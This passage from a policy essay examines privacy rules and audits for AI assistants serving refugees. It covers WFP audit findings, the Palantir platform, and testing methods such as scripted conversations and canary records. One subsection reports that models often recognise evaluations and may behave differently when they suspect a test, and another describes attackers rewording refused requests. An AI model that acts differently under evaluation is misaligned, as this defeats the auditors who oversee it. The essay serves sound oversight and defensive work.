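Secret orders also complicate clause 5. For almost two years, a British court order barred anyone from reporting the leak of the Afghan applicants' data or the order itself. An assistant that told users nobody had demanded their data might be repeating a claim its operator was legally unable to correct. It should explain who could obtain the data and never promise that nobody has.

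### Firm rules or judgement

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Spec, which he describes as a set of rules for action, with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic's reason for its approach, as quoted by Enterprise AI World, is that models in new situations need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". The contrast is partial, since Anthropic also has absolute prohibitions and OpenAI asks its models to consider the purpose of an instruction.

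Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate, and considers them most useful when mistakes would be severe, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to keep pushing. Disclosing a refugee's identity meets all three conditions, because nobody can take the data back, the assistant cannot verify who is asking, and an attacker can keep rewording the request. Clause 4 should therefore be firm. Clause 5 should be firm too, because users cannot protect themselves if the assistant misleads them about storage.

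Clause 1 needs judgement, because no list could cover every case where an answer depends on a personal detail. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, and the restaurant message seems to be one of them, since the woman's colleagues don't need to know that she is pregnant. Suppose instead she asks for help appealing against a cut to her food ration. If the programme gives pregnant women extra food, mentioning the pregnancy could help her, but a relative who collects the family's letters might read the appeal. The assistant should ask her what to include. An aid body could improve the draft by adding examples like this, where the same fact belongs in some messages but not others.

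A firm rule in a document does not guarantee firm behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests to list people by ethnicity. If each attempt is independent, someone who rewords the request 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13. The same is true whether the model refuses because of a rule or its own judgement. If the assistant's copy of the register does not include ethnicity, none of those attempts can retrieve it from that copy.

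Anthropic warns that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even when it hurts the person may learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than helping. This is a reason to explain clause 4 to the model and to pair each refusal with something useful, such as the counts for the caseworker or the tracing service for the father.

### What non-retention could cost people

A cautious assistant can delay urgent help. Suppose a woman writes that she was raped the previous night. Drugs that prevent HIV infection have to be started within 72 hours, so the assistant should direct her to a clinic before it explains who stores her message.

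She may then have to describe the attack again to a nurse, a police officer and a lawyer. A memory feature would spare her from repeating it to the assistant, but not to them. If she agrees, the assistant could send the clinic a short referral saying that she needs urgent care after an assault and would prefer a female nurse. The referral would share much less than her full account, but may spare her from explaining at the reception desk why she has come.

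Strict rules can also drive people to less careful tools. At the illustrative 2% yearly chance of loss, a service that keeps conversations for five years is almost 60 times as likely to lose one as an aid body that deletes them after 30 days. If the restrictions on an assistant that stored nothing drove more than about 17 in every 1,000 users to such a service, the result would be more exposure overall than if the assistant had kept conversations for 30 days. The true figure could be very different, since services are not equally secure, but an aid body should find out how many people give up on its assistant and where they go.

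Aid bodies must also keep some records. Auditors need evidence of payments, doctors need medical notes, and child protection staff need to know who took charge of a child. Clause 3 lets aid bodies keep these records in a case system, where they can limit who reads them, so the records do not have to stay in the chat log.

Bad advice is harder to handle. If an assistant gives a refugee the wrong deadline and she loses her appeal, the conversation may be her only proof. Deleting it immediately would protect the aid body from her complaint more than it would protect her. The aid body could offer her a copy at the end of each conversation, but she may have nowhere safe to keep it. It could also keep the conversation for a fixed period, such as 30 days, without her name, photographs or phone number. That would be an exception to clause 3, because the remaining details could still identify her,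 and the assistant would have to tell her about it under clause 5.

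## Auditing whether identity data is absent

It is harder to show that an organisation holds none of a person's data than to show that it holds some, because the auditor has to know every place a copy could be and search them all, rather than find a single copy. Auditors in the aid sector have mostly checked whether organisations have rules and staff to protect data, which is easier.

### What WFP's auditors found

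A November 2017 report by WFP's internal auditors examined the agency's management of recipients' data. Above Whispers' *Audit Exposes UN Food Agency Poor Data-Handling* (2018), a repost of an article by the news agency IRIN, describes failings in both digital and paper systems. The auditors called for "major improvement", and WFP promised to fix the weaknesses and spend more on its systems. According to Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal*, SCOPE held data on 30 million people by the time WFP announced its partnership with the software company Palantir in 2019.

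In February 2020 WFP's auditors reported that the agency had no programme for managing the privacy and security risks of outside suppliers, and no consistent way to check how suppliers and partners protected data.

The most detailed audit, WFP (2023), covered WFP's partners, the organisations that register people and distribute food on its behalf. WFP had contracts with 977 of them in 2021, and the auditors tested 16. They also sampled nine country offices, of which only four had carried out privacy impact assessments. More than half of the partners tested had no rules on how long to keep data, about two thirds did not encrypt it, and about 90% kept no inventory of the equipment and cloud services that held it. Several had also lost equipment or had it stolen, and had treated this as a loss of property without telling WFP or considering the people whose data was on it.

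When a contract ends, WFP asks the partner for a written statement that it has destroyed or deleted the data. A partner that does not know which laptops held its lists could sign that statement in good faith while copies remain.

WFP agreed to act on the 2023 findings by March and June 2024. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) gives some idea of what followed. A review of nine country offices, issued in December 2025, found that data protection was still inconsistent and that some offices had no data protection measures in their procedures. WFP had also removed its regional data protection leads during its 2025 restructuring. Across all subjects, 181 of the 483 actions WFP had agreed with its auditors were overdue at the end of 2025, up from 129 a year earlier, although it had closed many more actions than in 2024.

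Outsiders know about these weaknesses because WFP publishes its internal audits, with some exceptions. An agency that publishes no audits may seem to have fewer problems only because outsiders can't see them. But WFP explains on its *Audit Reports* web page that each report gives the status of agreed actions on the day it was published, and that it cannot answer questions about individual reports. Readers can therefore learn what was wrong in 2023, but usually not whether WFP has fixed it.

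### The Palantir platform

Palantir sells data analysis software to clients that include the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration authorities. WFP uses Palantir's Foundry software to run the Digital Operations and Transformation System (DOTS), which supports most of its logistics. When WFP announced the partnership, it expected better access to its data to improve supply chains, cash transfers and nutrition programmes.

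Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, quotes a leaked audit from August 2025. WFP's auditors found that privacy concerns about DOTS "have not been adequately addressed" since the partnership began, and that WFP had no "clearly defined exit strategy". They rated the privacy and risk management failures high priority.

The leaked document is probably the audit of data platforms and governance in the Inspector General's annual report. That audit led to 13 agreed actions, four of them high priority, and gave the second-best of four ratings, "some improvement needed". According to the published summary, WFP needed to improve the governance of DOTS, finish defining which uses of personal data count as high-risk, and assess the privacy risks of SCOPE, eight years after the 2017 audit. An audit with a moderate overall rating can include a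 serious finding, but someone who read only the summary would not learn that the auditors thought WFP had left privacy concerns unresolved for years.

WFP kept the partnership, but sources differ on when it renewed the contract. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) reported on 10 August that WFP was preparing to renew. The campaign group Tech for Bad, in its petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), expected WFP to sign that month, while the open letter dates a five-year renewal to July. By mid-October, APC's *Drop Palantir* (2026) also described the contract as renewed. The letter's signatories say that nobody outside WFP can fully assess the risk without seeing the contract.

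Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, told a UN committee that "no personal identifying information" passes through DOTS, the Palantir software. The signatories reply that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the main applications used with SCOPE, for "data reconciliation". Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the recipient data in the platform as aggregate.

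All three accounts could be true. DOTS might compare the food delivered to a site with the number of rations SCOPE recorded there, without receiving any names. But if it used household numbers, it would hold identity data, because anyone with access to SCOPE could look those numbers up. An independent auditor could settle this by searching the DOTS tables for names and household numbers and publishing the result. The letter acknowledges a lack of proof that anyone has misused the data.

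### Testing how the assistant behaves

An audit of an AI assistant would need to cover how the model behaves, which routes its messages take and where copies of them remain. Auditors can test the model's behaviour with scripted conversations that give it a chance to mishandle identity data.

In one script, a woman asks how to renew her refugee card and mentions that her brother is hiding in a particular village. The assistant passes if it explains the renewal without asking for her name and keeps both the brother and the village out of its saved notes, web searches and summary for staff. The auditor has to see the assistant's calls to other programs as well as its replies, because the assistant could leave the brother's name out of a reply but include it in a search query.

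Other scripts, such as one in which a father reports a missing child, should require identity data. Otherwise, an assistant that refused to discuss anyone would get a perfect score. The auditor should also vary the language, put details in photographs and voice messages, and have a stranger ask what the woman said.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) is a similar test for general-purpose assistants. It gives AI agents tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum, along with private details that the tasks do not need. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models sometimes used those details anyway, though less often when instructed to protect privacy. The researchers concluded that watching an agent do a task is a more realistic test than asking the model questions about privacy.

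*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested how models use remembered information about invented users, each with more than 100 personal attributes. For each task, some attributes were necessary to share and others were inappropriate. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. It leaked different attributes on different runs of the same prompt. Asking models to be careful tended to make them share everything or nothing.

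Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so these rates may not apply to current assistants. The CIMemories results still give auditors a reason to run each script many times, since a model that protects a detail once may reveal it on the fifth attempt. Both benchmarks give the model the private information at the start, so an aid body also needs to test whether its assistant asks for details it does not need, or saves them.

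### What a clean result can prove

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 conversations and finds no leak. If the true leak rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For an assistant that handles two million conversations a year, this allows anywhere from zero to about 2,000 leaks a year.

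| Tests with no leak | Highest leak rate at 95% confidence | Leaks this allows in two million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 20 |

With no leaks, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. One leak in 3,000 tests would raise it to about 0.16%, or 3,200 leaks.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and together resemble real use. If the auditor runs 30 scripts 100 times each, she has 3,000 results but only 30 situations. If leaks depend mainly on the situation, she can conclude only that the assistant leaks in fewer than about 10% of situations.

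Rare conversations can cause most of the harm. Suppose 20,000 of the two million conversations, or 1%, include a photograph of an identity card. A random set of 3,000 tests would include about 30 such photographs, and 30 clean results would still be consistent with as many as about 1,900 leaks among the 20,000. If the auditor ran 3,000 tests with photographs and found no leaks, that upper limit would fall to about 20. She should test dangerous situations far more often than they occur and report the results for each kind separately.

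The software that looks for leaks can also miss some. If it misses one in five, there could be as many as about 2,500 leaks a year, rather than 2,000, even after 3,000 clean results. The auditor can measure the miss rate by adding known leaks to the transcripts and counting how many the software finds.

#### When the model suspects a test

Running more tests won't help if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

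An auditor can make scripts harder to recognise as tests by sending them from ordinary phones, through the same channel as everyone else, with spelling mistakes, long gaps and changes of subject. She can also compare conversations where the model's reasoning mentions a test with those where it does not. A large difference would be a warning, although a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The aid body's staff should not know the dates of the tests, since they could tighten the assistant's settings during them.

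The next two kinds of check depend much less on the model's cooperation, because they examine where the data went.

### Following planted identities

A canary record is an entry for a fictitious person whose details exist nowhere else. The auditor sends the details to the assistant as an ordinary user would, and later searches for them in places where they should not be. A test of the draft rule on deletion could work as follows:

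1. The aid body lists every system and outside company that can receive part of a message.
2. The auditor invents 200 people, each with a name, a card number and a story, and gives each of them a different route into the system, such as typed text, a photograph or a case that staff open.
3. She searches straight away, while the data should still be there, to confirm that her search can find it.
4. After the deletion deadline, she repeats the search in the logs, the saved memories, the case system and the backups, and asks the outside companies to do the same.

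Without the third step, the auditor could not tell whether the data had gone or her search didn't work.

Ten random digits make a good card number for an invented person, because in a system with a million real numbers of the same length, the chance that the invented number matches one of them by accident is about 1 in 10,000. But a search for the number will miss a summary that mentions only "a widow with six children who arrived by boat from the north". Each invented person therefore also needs an unusual combination of facts that would survive a summary or translation, and someone has to read the possible matches.

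A canary that turns up after the deadline proves that the aid body or a supplier kept the data, and the route it took helps to show where deletion failed. If none turns up, the result covers only the places the auditor searched. By the same arithmetic as before, 200 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. But deletion often fails for a whole system at once, for example because nobody included a backup in the schedule, and one canary in that backup would be enough to expose the problem.

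Canaries can also reveal a theft like the Gaza breach. If the auditor plants a phone number she has given to nobody else, any call to it suggests that someone has the file. This works only while the planted record is in the system, and a lack of calls is weak evidence that the file hasn't been stolen, because a thief may never call.

An invented household that an auditor plants in a food register looks exactly like the fraud that registration is meant to prevent, so she should keep a sealed list of the planted records and make sure none of them can collect rations. She should run emergency scripts on a separate copy of the assistant, because an invented report of a missing child could divert staff from helping a real one.

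Partners are the hardest to check. WFP's auditors found partners sending unencrypted lists by email and keeping data on personal devices. An auditor cannot search a caseworker's own phone without permission, so she cannot rule out that it holds a copy of the data.

### Proving that storage is empty

A computer can prove that it holds a file by answering questions about the contents, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. Evidence of deletion therefore always depends on an assumption about what happened to the file earlier.

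| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signed statement | Someone accepts responsibility for the deletion | Whether anyone searched for copies |
| An auditor's search | The data was not in those places on that day | Copies in other places |
| A destroyed encryption key | Nobody can read copies that need that key | Whether someone had already copied the key or the readable text |
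| Attested hardware | A particular program was running when the machine reported | Flaws in the program, and copies outside the machine |

If a system encrypts each conversation with its own key and stores the keys apart from the data, destroying a key, as Janus allows, makes even forgotten backups of that conversation unreadable. The auditor can check that the system destroyed the key on time, and then try to open an old backup.

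A short key lifetime also limits how much a thief can read. Two million conversations a year is about 5,500 a day. If keys last a day, someone who copies everything once can read about 5,500 conversations. That rises to about 164,000 if keys last 30 days, and to 10 million if the aid body keeps conversations for five years. Someone who stays undetected for 70 days, as the intruders at the Red Cross did, could still read about 390,000 conversations with one-day keys.

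Attested hardware helps an auditor check whether the aid body is running the software it showed her. A processor measures the program as it loads and signs the measurement with a key built in by the manufacturer. The auditor compares this with the measurement of the code she reviewed. If they match, and the reviewed code has no function for storing conversations, she has good reason to believe that this machine keeps none. The hardware has the same weaknesses as the enclave in Janus, and the check does not cover WhatsApp, the user's phone or a member of staff who photographs the screen.

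The auditor needs to confirm that every conversation goes through such a machine, for example by having the user's app refuse to connect to any other. This is hard to confirm when people reach the assistant through an ordinary messaging service.

### Keeping evidence of mistakes

An assistant that stores no data leaves no evidence of its errors. Aid organizations need that evidence to measure how often the assistant is wrong and to correct individual mistakes, and each purpose requires different records.

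An aid body can measure the assistant's quality with a small sample of conversations. If the assistant gives a poor answer a quarter of the time, a random sample of 400 conversations will estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. That is 0.02% of two million conversations. Reviewers could read the sample within a week, record the kinds of mistakes and delete the text. Asking people's permission would be fairer, but those who agree may have less sensitive questions, so the sample could miss the worst errors.

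The sample will almost never include the woman who lost her appeal because of a wrong deadline. If the aid body offers her a copy of the conversation, it could add a digital signature, a code that only its own key can produce. If she complained a year later, the aid body could then confirm that the copy was genuine without having kept one itself. But the signature would also help convince a soldier who searched her phone that the conversation was real, so she should be free to refuse the copy or send it straight to a lawyer.

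The aid body can also keep records that contain no identity data:

- the version of the model and the instructions in use on each date
- the number and type of details that the assistant sent to each service, without the details themselves
- every transcript of a conversation with an invented person

With these, staff could ask the same version of the assistant the woman's question and see whether it still gave the wrong deadline. The result would be useful but not conclusive, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The supplier may also have retired that version, which would rule out the test.

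Audits can be a reason to keep data. In its guidance on data protection clauses, WFP invites partners to tell it about any internal audit rules that require them to keep records for longer. An auditor who copies real conversations into her working papers then holds that data too, so she should inspect real data where it is stored, record only the result, and use invented people in her examples.

### Who could audit, and what they should publish

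Internal auditors already have access to an agency's systems, and a UN agency can open its files to them without giving up its immunity. But they report to the organisation they audit, and they are short of staff. WFP's Inspector General froze 11 posts in 2025 after a budget cut of 8.6%. At the current pace, WFP will audit its high-risk offices and functions about every three years and its low-risk ones about every 14 years. A supplier could replace an AI assistant's model several times between audits.

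Outside specialists could test more often. Refugee-led groups could run scripted conversations with only a phone and no special access, in languages and situations that a consultant would not think of. Searching for canaries requires access to logs, backups and suppliers' systems, and checking deletion requires the records of encryption keys as well as the code. The aid body has to write these access rights into its supplier contracts before it buys the assistant.

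Aid bodies and governments often skip this audit. Tech Policy Press' *Uncovering the humanitarian and nonprofit sectors AI governance crisis* gives the example of chatbots used by Ireland's Department of Justice, one of which gave asylum seekers information about legal procedures. Critics said the department had introduced them through an existing technology contract, without a separate process for buying and overseeing AI. Independent testers found the chatbots could give misleading answers on sensitive legal matters. The testers could check the answers from outside, but they couldn't check what the systems stored.

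A regulator could demand access even where no contract provides it, but only from organisations under its authority, such as GOAL. A UN agency would have to invite an outside auditor. WFP states that publishing its audits does not waive its immunity, and an agency could similarly let in an independent auditor without waiving its own.

The published report should give the number of tests of each kind, the number of leaks found and the highest leak rate consistent with the results. It should list the systems that the auditor searched and those she could not search, such as partners' phones. It should also give the model version, the date and who paid for the audit. The aid body should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a supplier, because a clean result applies only to the system that the auditor tested.

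The auditor could publish the result at once and the technical details after a fixed period, such as 90 days, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help thieves. The period would end whether or not the aid body had made the repair. She should keep some test scripts secret for longer, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them. The aid body should update the public list of agreed actions as it completes them, and have the auditor confirm each repair, so that people deciding whether to type their names into the assistant can see which problems remain.
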